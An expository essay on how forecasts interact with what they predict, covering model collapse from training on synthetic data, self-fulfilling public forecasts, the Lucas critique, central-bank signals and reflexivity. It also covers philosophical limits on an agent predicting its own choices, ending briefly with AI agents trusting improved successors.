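Machine-learning systems can also remove the variation they learn from. If people publish text written by a language model and developers train the next model on it, each model affects the data for the next. In the first widely noted study of this, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on text from the previous one. Quality fell with each generation, and their analysis showed that rare cases disappear first. When they kept 10% of the original data in every generation, the decline was minor.

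Sampling alone is enough to cause the loss. Suppose that a phrase occurs in one sentence in a thousand and that a model reproduces this frequency exactly. If its successor trains on 1,000 sentences from the model, there is a 37% chance that none contains the phrase. The successor will then never produce it, and neither will any later model that learns only from its predecessor. If the phrase survives, it might occur once or three times, and the successor learns that new frequency. Because nothing returns the frequency to its true value, it drifts like the random walk until either no sentence contains the phrase or every sentence does. Larger samples slow the drift but don't stop it.

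The outcome depends heavily on whether new data replace the old or are added to them. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also from 2024) analysed both cases in a simple regression model. When each generation's data replaced the last, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations. When all earlier data were kept, including the original, the error never exceeded about 1.64 times that of the first model. In the example of the phrase, keeping the original text ensures that a phrase in it stays in the training data, but doesn't restore a phrase that the original sample missed.

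Two papers published in 2025 made the conditions more precise. *When Models Don't Collapse*, by Barzilai and Shamir, proved that for a broad class of statistical models, keeping the old data prevents collapse even when real data become a vanishing share of the total. It also gave examples outside that class where models collapse rapidly even though the original data are kept. *Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob and colleagues, showed that in a regression setting where a fixed share of the training data is synthetic, even a very small share can stop additional data from improving the model. The results differ partly because the papers use different standards for collapse. A model whose error stays bounded has avoided collapse by Barzilai and Shamir's standard, but it may still perform worse than one trained on real data alone.

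A model can also have a low average error and still lose rare cases, because they contribute little to the average. Developers can protect these cases by collecting new examples from the world or by checking synthetic ones before training on them. Feng and colleagues found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that selecting synthetic data with a verifier could prevent the decline, even when the verifier was imperfect. The verifier adds information from outside the loop, but it would itself remove rare cases if it mistook unusual examples for errors.

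## People who anticipate the controller

Unlike the weather, people act on what they expect a controller to do, often before it has done anything. Firms postpone buying machines if they think a tax cut is coming, and depositors empty their accounts if they think a bank will close. To predict what people will do, the controller therefore has to account for what they expect it to do.

### Forecasts that cause or prevent what they predict

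Merton's solvent bank, which failed because its depositors believed a rumour, is the standard example of a self-fulfilling forecast. The main subject of his essay was racial prejudice. Many white trade unionists in the United States wanted to keep Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. Exclusion left Black workers with few jobs except those that employers offered during strikes, and thousands took them. As evidence that exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers.

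The unionists' forecast was accurate as long as their policy of exclusion lasted, and each strike seemed to confirm it. But it was wrong about what would happen if they changed the policy. As in closed-loop identification, they could have discovered the mistake by making that change.

Other forecasts prevent what they predict. If a radio bulletin predicts a jam on a bridge, drivers take the tunnel and the bridge stays clear. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" but did not pursue it.

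The economist Oskar Morgenstern had described a harder case in 1928, in a study of economic forecasting. Sherlock Holmes is fleeing from Professor Moriarty on the train to Dover, which stops once on the way. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, he will wait for him there, so Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can work that out too, so Holmes should stay on, and the reasoning continues without end. Whichever stop Moriarty predicts, Holmes has a reason to choose the other once he knows the prediction.

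Morgenstern and John von Neumann later solved this problem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) by forecasting probabilities. With the payoffs they chose, Holmes should get off early 60% of the time and Moriarty should go to Dover 60% of the time, which means Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time. Neither man can gain by changing his plan, even if he knows the other's probabilities. The forecast therefore remains correct when it is made public, but it provides almost no information. Moriarty still faces 0.97 bits of uncertainty about where Holmes will be, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss, and more intelligence would not reduce it.

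### A public forecast that comes true

Unlike Holmes, most people who hear a forecast have no motive to prove it wrong, but they may still change their behaviour in response. By the 1950s, some social scientists suspected that this made correct public forecasts impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on elections the same year, showed that such forecasts are still possible.

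Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises the argument. Let $P$ be the public forecast and $p$ the outcome that follows when people hear it. The response function $R$ connects them:

$$p = R(P)$$

A public forecast $P^*$ is correct if it is a fixed point, meaning that the outcome after it is published, $R(P^*)$, equals $P^*$. At least one such forecast exists if $R$ is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, and if forecasts and outcomes stay within the same fixed limits.

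A drawing is enough to prove this for a single quantity, such as a candidate's share of the vote. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 100%, and a diagonal where the two are equal. A curve shows the outcome that each forecast would produce. It starts on or above the diagonal, because the outcome can't be below 0, and ends on or below it, because the outcome can't be above 100%. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. Both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to any number of quantities.

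Suppose a candidate would win 56% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some voters shift towards whoever the forecast shows is behind. She loses half a point for every point the forecast puts her above 50%. In another town, she would win 52% without a forecast, but voters shift towards whoever is ahead, so she gains half a point for every point the forecast puts her above 50%.

| Forecast announced | Result where voters favour the trailing candidate | Result where voters favour the leading candidate |
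|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 52 |
| 52 | 55 | 53 |
| 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 56 | 53 | 55 |

A pollster who announces her private forecast, 56 in one town or 52 in the other, will be wrong in both towns, but she will be right in both if she announces 54. Real voters may shift in either direction. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues report in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published findings differ on how strong the two effects are.

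Simon's proof is open to the objection that votes are whole numbers, so the result moves in jumps, but this hardly matters in a large electorate. If the result is a continuous response to the forecast, rounded to the nearest whole vote, the best forecast misses by half a vote at most.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster still has to find it. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in forecasting social events is making a correct private forecast, one that nobody else hears. Palacio-Vera objects that a public forecaster needs to know much more, including how much people will believe her. If voters in the first town took the polls less seriously and shifted by only a fifth of a point, announcing 54 would lead to a result of 55.2, and the correct forecast would be 55. He also cites Rothschild's 1964 model of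 a farm market, in which the price never reaches equilibrium if the public forecast is even slightly wrong.

A forecaster who does not know $R$ can try to learn from her mistakes. If the first town voted repeatedly and she announced each result as her next forecast, her forecasts would go from 56 to 53, 54.5 and 53.75, halving the error each time. If voters shifted by more than a point for each point in the forecast, the errors would grow.

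Better procedures than this exist. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster (2008) studied players who repeatedly choose their best action according to a public forecast. The forecaster only has to be calibrated, in a slightly weakened sense. Calibration means, for example, that events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. They proved that the forecasts are then frequently close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. So forecasts can often come close to a fixed point even if nobody has calculated one, although this is guaranteed only in the long run and the game must stay the same.

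There may also be several fixed points. Suppose 5% of a bank's depositors withdraw their money if the forecast of withdrawals is 20% or lower, 95% withdraw if the forecast is 60% or higher, and the share rises linearly in between. Forecasts of 5%, 32% and 95% are then all correct. If everyone believes the forecaster, whichever of the three she announces will happen, so her forecast error is zero because she controls the outcome rather than because she discovered it.

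The usual scoring rules reward honesty only when the forecast has no influence on the outcome, so rewarding such a forecaster for accuracy does not always lead her to a fixed point. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* studies systems that influence what they predict and are scored on the result. Suppose a bank's chance of failing is 20% plus 0.6 times the chance the forecaster announces. A forecast of 50% is a fixed point, because the bank then fails 50% of the time, but the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss and the mean squared error is 0.25. If she announces 100%, the bank fails 80% of the time. Her forecast is 20 points too high, but the mean squared error falls to 0.20 because she has made the outcome less uncertain.

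If the response is discontinuous, there may be no fixed point. Suppose a newspaper names only the expected winner. If it names the favourite, her supporters stay at home and she loses with 48%. If it names her rival, they turn out and she wins with 53%. Both announcements are wrong, though a forecast of her exact share could still be right if turnout responded to it gradually. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extended the question to an economy of traders facing uncertainty. There, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data, even if people respond smoothly and the economy is otherwise well behaved.

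In Palacio-Vera's own model, these difficulties depend on the kind of people involved. His "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and his "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Everyone revises their expectations after a forecast error. With enough hermits, the outcome returns to a single stable level. A correct public forecast is then possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe her. If everyone is a tracker, a forecaster whom people fully believe can make a correct public forecast even where a correct private one is impossible. She mainly needs credibility, since without it she cannot bring about what she announces.

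### The Lucas critique

A government influences people mainly through its policies, and they can respond to a policy before it takes effect. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that this undermined the way economists used their models. They estimated an equation of the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ includes the policy settings, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\theta$ is a list of fixed numbers estimated from past data, such as the share of extra income that people spend. To compare two policies, they put different values of $x$ into the equation and kept $\theta$ the same.

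Lucas objects that the equation summarises the decision rules of households and firms, who choose the best rules they can given their expectations, and that those expectations depend on how the government behaves. A change of policy will therefore change $\theta$, and a forecast that holds $\theta$ fixed will be wrong, however well the equation fitted the past.

Lucas's example of an investment tax credit shows how large the error can be. In his model, a firm deciding whether to buy a machine compares the cost now with the cost next year. A permanent credit makes machines cheaper in both years. A credit that will soon end also gives the firm a reason to buy early, so it raises this year's purchases much more. Using estimates of 14% a year for the cost of capital and 15% for depreciation, he found that a credit firms expected to last one year and rarely be absent for more than a year would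 stimulate investment about seven times as much as one they thought permanent. For a credit that lasted one year on average and returned after an average of five years, the ratio was about 4.5. These ratios assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected a more realistic delay to reduce them somewhat.

The critique became best known for its application to inflation and output. In Lucas's model, a seller sees the price of her own product rise but can't tell whether demand for it has increased or all prices are rising. She therefore produces a little more. Let $\pi$ be inflation and $\pi^e$ the inflation that people expected. With the seller's responsiveness set to 1 for simplicity, output differs from its normal level by

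$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of prices between markets and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level. If both variances are 1 and people expect 2% inflation, a year with 4% inflation has output 1% above normal. An economist would find a dependable relation in the records. But if the government used it and aimed for 4% every year, people would come to expect 4%, and output would return to normal.

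Surprising people more often doesn't work either. If policy raised the variance of the general price level from 1 to 9, sellers would learn that a higher price usually means inflation and mostly ignore it, so the same two-point surprise would raise output by only 0.2%.

Lucas praised the models' accuracy over the next few quarters and attributed it to forecasters re-estimating their equations and correcting for recent errors. If $\theta$ drifts like a random walk, these corrections keep short-run errors small, but uncertainty about a policy's long-run effects has no limit. But an explicitly temporary tax could change behaviour at once and spoil even a short-run forecast.

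### How often policy changes have broken forecasts

Economists responded to Lucas by trying to model what determines the decision rules, such as people's preferences, firms' technology and how both form expectations. If those stay the same when policy changes, economists can calculate how $\theta$ will change under each new policy. Unlike the older equations, such a model is meant to forecast what would happen under policies that nobody has tried.

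Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon soon argued that this remedy is itself open to Lucas's critique, as *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* (1984) reports. If governments sometimes change their rules, sensible people will allow for the next change, so a model in which they expect the present rule to last forever gets their expectations wrong.

The failures that Lucas had predicted were hard to find in practice. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) went through all the articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cited his paper. They found virtually no evidence for the critique, and numerous studies that contradicted it for particular relations.

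Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, tested it directly on US data from 1966 to 1997. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, under a new chairman, Paul Volcker, changed how it set policy. An equation for its interest rate decisions, fitted to the years before the change, had typical errors of 0.77 percentage points in those years and 1.85 afterwards. Estrella and Fuhrer then tested whether the behaviour of inflation and output had also changed. They compared a backward-looking model, in which both depend on their own past, with forward-looking models based on rational choice, which were designed to remain valid after such a change.

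The backward-looking model held up better. When the researchers split the data at 1979, the model appeared to shift, but chance would produce a shift at least that large 35% of the time. For the better of the two forward-looking models, the figure was 0.15%. The backward-looking model also forecast inflation after 1979 one quarter ahead, using only relations estimated from pre-1979 data, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.93 with actual inflation.

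This evidence is less damaging to Lucas than it looks. Tests that allowed for a break at any date, instead of an assumed one, found instability in the backward-looking model too. Lucas also expected forecasts one quarter ahead to stay accurate when policy changed. Estrella and Fuhrer point out that a model may pass because past policy changes were modest, and could still fail after a larger one. Lucas could cite a failure from his own time as well. The standard equations had roughly forecast the start of the early 1970s inflation, but not the worsening relation between inflation and unemployment that followed.

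His logic shows that a policy change can break a relation, but not how much the relation will shift. In the US data the shift was often too small to detect, perhaps because people were slow to revise their expectations or did not follow the central bank closely.

### Signals that disappear when the controller uses them

Anticipation can also spoil the information a controller relies on. Professional forecasters and bond traders may know things about the economy that a central bank does not, so the bank might adjust interest rates until private forecasts of inflation equal its target. Bernanke and Woodford examined this proposal in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997). If it worked perfectly, forecasters would expect the bank to offset every shock and would always predict inflation on target. The bank could then not learn from their forecasts which shocks to offset.

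Suppose forecasters can see a shock to inflation with a standard deviation of 1 point, while the bank sees only their published forecast, with an error of 0.1 points. The bank cuts inflation by $k$ points for each point by which the published forecast exceeds the target. Forecasters know this, so only $1/(1+k)$ of the shock shows up in their forecast. The bank's response also multiplies the publication error by $k$, and the variance of inflation becomes

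$$\frac{1}{(1+k)^2} + 0.01\,k^2$$

A moderate response of $k = 2.5$ reduces inflation's typical deviation from 1 point to 0.38. With $k = 10$, the deviation returns to 1 point because the forecasts hardly move with the shock and the bank is mostly reacting to errors.

In Bernanke and Woodford's model, where prices adjust slowly, if a central bank strictly targets private forecasts, usually no set of expectations would prove correct. Looser rules based on forecasts often allow several such sets, and the economy could settle into any of them. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts may help a central bank, but that it also needs its own model of the economy.

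*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) describes a similar problem with share prices. Suppose a supervisor wants to help a bank whenever it is worth less than 50, and that help adds 20 to its value. Traders know the bank's value and expect the supervisor to act correctly. They pay 60 if the bank is worth 40, because they count on the help, and they also pay 60 if it is worth 60 without help. The supervisor therefore can't tell from the price whether the bank needs help. If the supervisor never acted on the price, it would show the bank's value exactly.

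If the supervisor's own inspection is accurate to within 10, the supervisor can tell 40 from 60 and can then work out the exact value from the price. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott conclude that market information and the controller's own information are complements. A controller that stops collecting its own data because market information seems better will also learn less from the market.

### How much further Soros goes

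The results so far leave some room for forecasting. Soros's theory of reflexivity leaves much less. In *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987) he wrote it as a pair of functions. People's view $y$ depends on the situation $x$, and the situation depends in turn on their view:

$$y = f(x), \qquad x = \Phi(y) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \Phi(f(x))$$

Soros concluded that this loop produces never-ending change instead of an equilibrium. But the last equation has the same form as Grunberg and Modigliani's, so if the combined function is continuous and bounded, it has a fixed point, a situation that leads people to a view that reproduces the situation. The loop by itself therefore does not rule out equilibrium or correct forecasts. Soros's conclusion depends on his premise that people are fallible, and on the further claim that their fallibility keeps them from finding the fixed point or staying there.

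His examples are meant to show how they miss it. In the 1970s, international banks judged whether developing countries could repay their loans by comparing their debts with measures such as exports. The banks treated these ratios as facts about the borrowers, but their own lending was supporting the borrowers' economies and improving the ratios. More lending seemed justified until the banks became cautious. Then the ratios worsened, and the debt crisis of the 1980s followed. A banker who understood this loop might have seen that the loans were fragile, but not when other banks would stop lending.

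Lucas assumes that people eventually understand the policy they live under, and his critique concerns systematic changes that an economist could in principle calculate. Soros holds that people's misunderstandings persist and that nobody can calculate their effects. The US evidence partly supports Soros. The backward-looking equations fitted the data much better than models in which people have rational expectations, so people probably did not form expectations as those models assume. But the same equations stayed fairly stable for decades, which is hard to reconcile with never-ending change. Soros's best examples come from financial markets, which may behave differently.

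### Promises that make people easier to predict

If people's behaviour depends on what they expect a controller to do, the controller can make them more predictable by making its plans clear. Lucas reached the same conclusion about economic policy. When a government changes policy through a series of unexplained decisions, people find out gradually and their responses follow no pattern an economist could estimate. Forecasting becomes possible again if the government adopts a rule that everyone understands. He wrote that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence."

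Suppose a forecaster thinks firms are equally likely to regard the tax credit as permanent, with an effect on investment of 1, or as lasting one year, with an effect of 7. Her best forecast is 4, and she will be wrong by 3 either way. A credible law that fixes how long the credit lasts removes this error, but not other uncertainty about investment.

Promises can also remove an unwanted fixed point. If the government guarantees deposits, people have little reason to withdraw their money because others might, so a forecast of a run no longer causes one. In 1934, the first year of federal deposit insurance in the United States, nine insured banks failed, after more than 9,000 bank failures in the previous four years. Insurance doesn't explain the whole drop, because many weak banks had already closed and other reforms came at the same time. The guarantee works only for the deposits it covers.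 In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day from Silicon Valley Bank, where most deposits were above the insured limit.

Inflation targets rely on the same mechanism. Suppose inflation each year equals what people expected plus a random shock of 1 point. If they expect last year's inflation to continue, inflation is a random walk, and a forecast ten years ahead has a typical error of 3.2 points. If they always expect the target, every shock lasts one year and the error is 1 point at any horizon. Belief in the target partly replaces the feedback used in the original random walk.

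In *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson (2010) used bond prices to measure whether economic news changed the inflation that investors expected many years ahead. News changed these expectations in the United States, which had no official inflation target at the time, but hardly changed them in Sweden, which had one. In the United Kingdom, expectations reacted to news until the Bank of England gained the power to set interest rates in 1997, and then stopped reacting. Britain had already had a target for five years by then, so announcing a target was apparently not enough until investors trusted the institution responsible for it.

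Most people who set prices and wages are not bond investors. New Zealand was the first country to adopt an inflation target, but a survey of managers there about 25 years later found that many did not know what the target was (Kumar, Afrouzi and colleagues, *Inflation Targeting Does Not Anchor Inflation Expectations*, 2015). The managers' forecasts varied widely and were well above actual inflation. Ball and Sheridan found in *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* that countries with targets had improved more than others mainly because they had started from worse positions.

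The inflation of 2021 and 2022 was a harder test. In the University of Michigan's survey of US households, the median inflation forecast for the following year rose above 5%, but the median for the next five to ten years stayed close to 3%. Households seem to have expected inflation to fall eventually, perhaps because they expected the Federal Reserve to bring it down. Their long-run expectations were easy to predict throughout, even though inflation was not.

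A promise that people believe can also make rare forecasting errors larger. In September 2011 the Swiss National Bank promised not to let the euro fall below 1.20 francs, and for more than three years it didn't. Companies and investors made plans that were safe only as long as the bank kept its promise. In January 2015, three days after a senior official had called the limit a cornerstone of policy, the bank abandoned it, and the franc rose by more than 10% against the euro in a day. Forecasts that relied on the promise had been accurate for years, and the remaining uncertainty was about whether the bank would keep it.

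## Controllers that must predict their own choices

The companies that relied on the Swiss franc's limit had to forecast what the Swiss National Bank would do. The bank also had to forecast its own next decision, since the exchange rate depended heavily on it. The more influence a controller has, the more this uncertainty matters. Suppose the owner of the boiler from the first section thinks she is equally likely to run it for two hours tomorrow or not at all. Her indecision causes a forecast error of 3 degrees for a small study, but only 0.1 degrees for a church hall. If the weather adds an error of 1 degree in both places, her own choice accounts for 90% of the mean squared error in the study and 1% in the hall.

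A controller can remove uncertainty about its own choice by deciding, but several philosophers and scientists have argued that no agent can fully predict its own decisions before making them.

### Popper and MacKay

Karl Popper argued in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950) that a calculating machine could not fully predict its own future, even in a world with strictly deterministic laws. To predict itself, the machine needs a description of its own state. But storing that description changes its memory, so the description must include that change, then the change made by storing the updated description, and so on. Popper also used Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. He argued that the machine can't predict whether it will be able to answer a future question about whether its own information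 is consistent.

A machine could avoid the problem in the second argument by answering all such questions with an error message, which is easy to predict. According to the first argument, a machine can store only a limited amount about itself, but a controller seldom needs a complete description. For example, the owner has to know how long she will run the boiler, but she doesn't have to know the state of every cell in her brain.

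The brain scientist Donald MacKay asked what a person could correctly believe about her own choice. Imagine that a scientist has a complete description of Ann's brain and calculates that she will choose porridge over prunes. MacKay assumed that any change in Ann's beliefs changes her brain, so the description would stop being accurate if she came to believe it. The scientist could look for a description that would become accurate if she believed it, but that one would be inaccurate if she didn't. So there is no complete description that Ann would be right to believe and wrong to reject. MacKay called her choice "logically indeterminate" until she makes it, even if the scientist can predict it without telling her.

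This holds for complete descriptions of her brain but not always for the choice itself. If Ann would eat porridge whatever she believed, "Ann will eat porridge" is true whether or not she accepts it. She could also accept without error a description that becomes accurate when she believes it, which is a fixed point like the pollster's forecast of 54%.

### An agent who defies predictions

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) classed Popper's limits as limits on computers, MacKay's as limits on belief and his own as limits on inference. His argument has three premises. An agent chooses rationally between at least two options. She cares more about surprising a predictor than about any difference between the options. She knows all the predictor's data and has time to work out what they imply before she chooses.

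Suppose Ann values an Italian dinner at 10, a Thai dinner at 7 and surprising the predictor at 5. If the data imply that she will choose Italian, she works this out and chooses Thai, which is then worth 12 (7 + 5). If they imply Thai, she chooses Italian, which is then worth 15 (10 + 5). Both predictions would be false, but accurate data cannot imply a falsehood. Scriven concluded that accurate data imply no prediction of her choice, and that some events are unpredictable in principle even if the world is deterministic. A programmer could easily build a computer that behaves like Ann.

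In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson argue that Scriven's case for human unpredictability assumes that the predictor and the agent can both finish their calculations. Each has to work out what the other will do, so the length of each calculation depends on the length of the other. Suppose each needs more steps than the other carries out. If the predictor has a million steps and the agent has two million, she can reproduce the prediction and defy it. If she has only half a million, the predictor finishes and she can't respond in time. They can't both have enough steps, because each number would have to be larger than the other. For every predictor there may be an agent who can evade it, and for every agent a predictor who can catch her, but it doesn't follow that any single agent can evade every predictor.

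So far this is a limit on computing in time. Showing the agent the prediction turns it into a limit of logic. Let a predictor write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at noon, and let a machine read the slip a minute later and display the other digit. With $P$ for the prediction and $A$ for the machine's action, a correct prediction needs

$$P = A \quad\text{and}\quad A = 1 - P$$

which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. A faster computer doesn't help. Yet nothing about the machine is mysterious. If the predictor always writes 0 when it can't find an answer, everyone can foresee that the machine will display 1, including the predictor, which merely can't write this on the slip. Scriven's claim that the data imply no prediction therefore goes too far.

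If the predictor may write a probability $P$, and the machine displays 1 with probability $1-P$, the equations do have a solution: a forecast of 50% is correct. Scriven replied that an agent can also falsify forecasts of probabilities, for instance by doing something 30% of the time when the forecast is 70%. But a forecast of 50% is still correct under that rule. An agent can falsify every forecast only if her response jumps, for example if she always acts when the forecast is below 50% and never acts otherwise.

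An agent who forecasts her own choice always knows the forecast before she chooses. She proves it wrong only if she wants to, or if it happens to give her a reason to act differently. Scriven's agent shows that accurate self-prediction is not guaranteed for every possible agent, but most agents could still predict themselves well most of the time.

### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved a more general version that doesn't depend on motives. An inference device consists of two functions on $U$, the set of all possible histories of the universe. The setup $X$ is the device's configuration, including the question it has to answer, and the conclusion $Y$ is its yes-or-no answer. The device infers a quantity if, for every question of the form "does the quantity have this value?", there is a setup for which the device answers correctly in every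 history with that setup.

No device can infer every quantity. The proof uses a question about the device's own conclusion, "Will your answer be no?" If the device answers yes, it is wrong because its answer isn't no. If it answers no, it is also wrong, because its answer is no.

A question about the outside world can have the same effect. Under deterministic laws, all the states of the universe in which a computer's display shows "yes" at noon lead to a particular set of states at midnight. If the computer is asked to display at noon whether the universe will be outside that set at midnight, either answer will be wrong, because the universe will be inside the set if the display shows "yes" and outside it if the display shows "no". This does not depend on chaos or quantum randomness, and Wolpert points out that it holds however long the computer runs, even if its program contains the right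 answer. His later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), adds that it holds even if the universe has only finitely many possible states.

Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot both infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. In a probabilistic version, a device scores 1 if it is always right and 0 if it does no better than a coin toss. For two devices, each with two equally likely setups chosen independently, the product of their scores is at most 1/4. Both can score 1/2, which means each is right 75% of the time.

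The theorems extend to control, because Wolpert counts a device as controlling something only if it can force any value and correctly conclude which value it forced. So no device can control its own conclusion in this sense.

These logical limits rule out only a guarantee of correct answers to every question. Wolpert says they are often irrelevant because people usually care about particular quantities, and for any single quantity, some device can infer it. The owner of a boiler, for example, doesn't need to answer a question designed to make whatever she answers wrong.

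### Can someone who is deciding give odds on her decision?

Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent can assign probabilities to her options while she is still choosing. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that she shouldn't. He starts from the idea that an agent must regard each option she is choosing between as a serious possibility.

Ann is deciding between a concert and an evening at home, and she prefers the concert. Someone offers her a bet that pays £10 if she goes. Since she can buy the bet and then go, she should accept any price below £10. If the odds she accepts measure her probabilities, she must be certain that she will go. Staying at home is then no longer a serious possibility, so she has only one option. The same reasoning would apply to every choice, so a theory of rational choice would never rule out an available option. To avoid this,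 Levi holds that she should not assign probabilities to her options.

Levi acknowledges that his argument depends on treating betting odds as probabilities. This is a weak point because the bet gives Ann another reason to go, and the price she accepts reflects what she can bring about as well as what she expected beforehand. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, who defended a similar view in 1977, consider probabilities for one's own choices useless for deliberation, though Levi does not claim that having them is contradictory. To compare the concert with staying at home, Ann needs to know how good each would be if she chose it, and the chance that she will choose it adds nothing.

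Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* describes the thesis that it is irrational for an agent to consider, while deliberating, evidence about what she is likely to do. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* rejects the main arguments for this thesis and suggests several uses for the probabilities an agent assigns to her own choices. If someone who has smoked on nine of the last ten evenings ignores that record when deciding whether to smoke tonight, she may not bother to give her cigarettes to a friend. James Joyce also rejects the thesis. He allows an agent to have beliefs about what she will do that differ from her past record, because those beliefs help to bring the action about.

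Part of the dispute is about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2018) argues that Joyce's disagreement with Levi depends on how each uses "intention", "prediction" and "belief". *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) still defends a core of the thesis, treating it as a case of a more general feature of thinking about one's own mind. Someone who asks herself whether she believes it is raining looks at the sky rather than into her mind. Likewise, when Ann asks herself whether she will go to the concert, she thinks about the concert.

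The disagreement matters less for a controller's forecasts than it seems. Levi allows Ann to predict her choice when she isn't deliberating, so on Monday the boiler's owner could estimate the week's fuel use from her past habits, then decide on the heating each evening. Even if Levi is right, the gap in her forecast lasts only until she decides. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) raises a separate issue, whether a free agent's nonrandom choice can be unpredictable even to someone with full information about her.

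### Certainty from deciding

Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart argued in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958) that people can know their future actions without forecasting them. Once Ann has weighed the reasons and decided to go to a concert, her certainty that she will go comes from her decision, not from evidence about her habits. If she were already certain from such evidence, they argued, she would have nothing left to decide.

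Elizabeth Anscombe drew a similar distinction in *Intention* (1957). "I am going to be sick" is usually a prediction, whereas "I am going to take a walk" usually expresses an intention. She compared a man's shopping list with the notes of a detective who follows him and records what he buys. If the detective's notes differ from what is in the basket, the notes are wrong, but if the shopping list differs, the mistake is in what the man did.

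A controller can know its choice without calculating it in advance, because it can choose now. This answers part of the argument from Popper to Wolpert. But deciding settles only what someone intends to do, and they may not do it. Anscombe herself allowed that a man could be determined not to break down under torture and yet be certain that he would.

### Tomorrow and ten years ahead

Ann decides tonight to catch the seven o'clock train tomorrow. She knows nearly everything relevant to the choice, and her aims will hardly change overnight. Unless she often oversleeps, her decision is a better guide to which train she will catch than any study of her past journeys.

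She also decides to sell her house in ten years. Suppose that each day there is a 1 in 5,000 chance that she permanently drops a plan because she learns something or wants something new. Her plan for tomorrow then has a 99.98% chance of surviving, and her ten-year plan has a 48% chance. She may feel equally sure of both tonight, but to predict whether she will sell the house, she needs evidence about how people like her change, much as she would if she were forecasting someone else.

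People may be poor at predicting their own choices. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people for *The End of History Illusion* (2013). People expected their personalities, values and tastes to change less over the next decade than people ten years older reported theirs had changed over the last one. Some of the difference could come from the older people exaggerating how much they had changed.

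New information and new aims make a controller's own choices hard to predict in different ways. Suppose Ann will sell only if she thinks the house is more likely than not to flood. She now puts the chance at 30%, and a survey will either raise it to 90% or lower it to 10%. Her present estimate implies a 25% chance that the survey will raise it, since 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 10 = 30. She can't say whether she will sell, but she knows the odds and what she will do after either result. If she might stop caring about floods, she also needs a forecast of her own values, which the survey won't provide.

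### Knowing the rule instead of the choice

Ann's plan to sell after a bad survey is a policy, and forecasts conditional on a policy avoid much of the difficulty. Wolpert makes a related point against earlier writers who claimed that a prediction of one's own future can't account for the effect of learning it. He says engineers already refute this with adaptive control and with Bellman's equations, which work backwards from the end of a plan to find the best action in every situation that could arise.

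A controller with a simple, fixed policy may not need to forecast its actions. In the random walk, nobody can predict a push far in the future, because it will cancel a random step that hasn't happened yet. But anyone who knows the policy can still forecast the position well.

When a controller's policy is complicated, computing time again limits how far ahead its choices can be predicted. A chess program that searches for a minute before each move follows a fixed rule, but unless there is a shortcut, predicting its move also takes a minute of searching. The prediction therefore comes too late for anyone to prepare much before the program moves.

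A policy can remain predictable while the controller learns. If the controller updates its estimates by a fixed formula, that formula is part of the policy, and the controller's later choices depend on data it hasn't yet seen. Prediction becomes harder if the controller can also rewrite the formula or its own aims, because a forecast must then include the rule by which it chooses those changes, and that rule may also change.

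Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* (2015) discusses this case for artificial agents that build improved versions of themselves. An agent can't usually predict exactly what a more capable successor will do, because if it could, it could make the same choices itself. It may still be able to predict the result, as a weak chess player can expect a champion to win without foreseeing the moves. This works only if the agent has good reason to think that the successor is competent and has the intended aims.

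An agent that insists on proof can't justify trusting all of its successor's proofs just because the successor uses the same formal system. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can't prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system proves it. The agent could rely on tests instead, but they may miss situations that the successor meets later.

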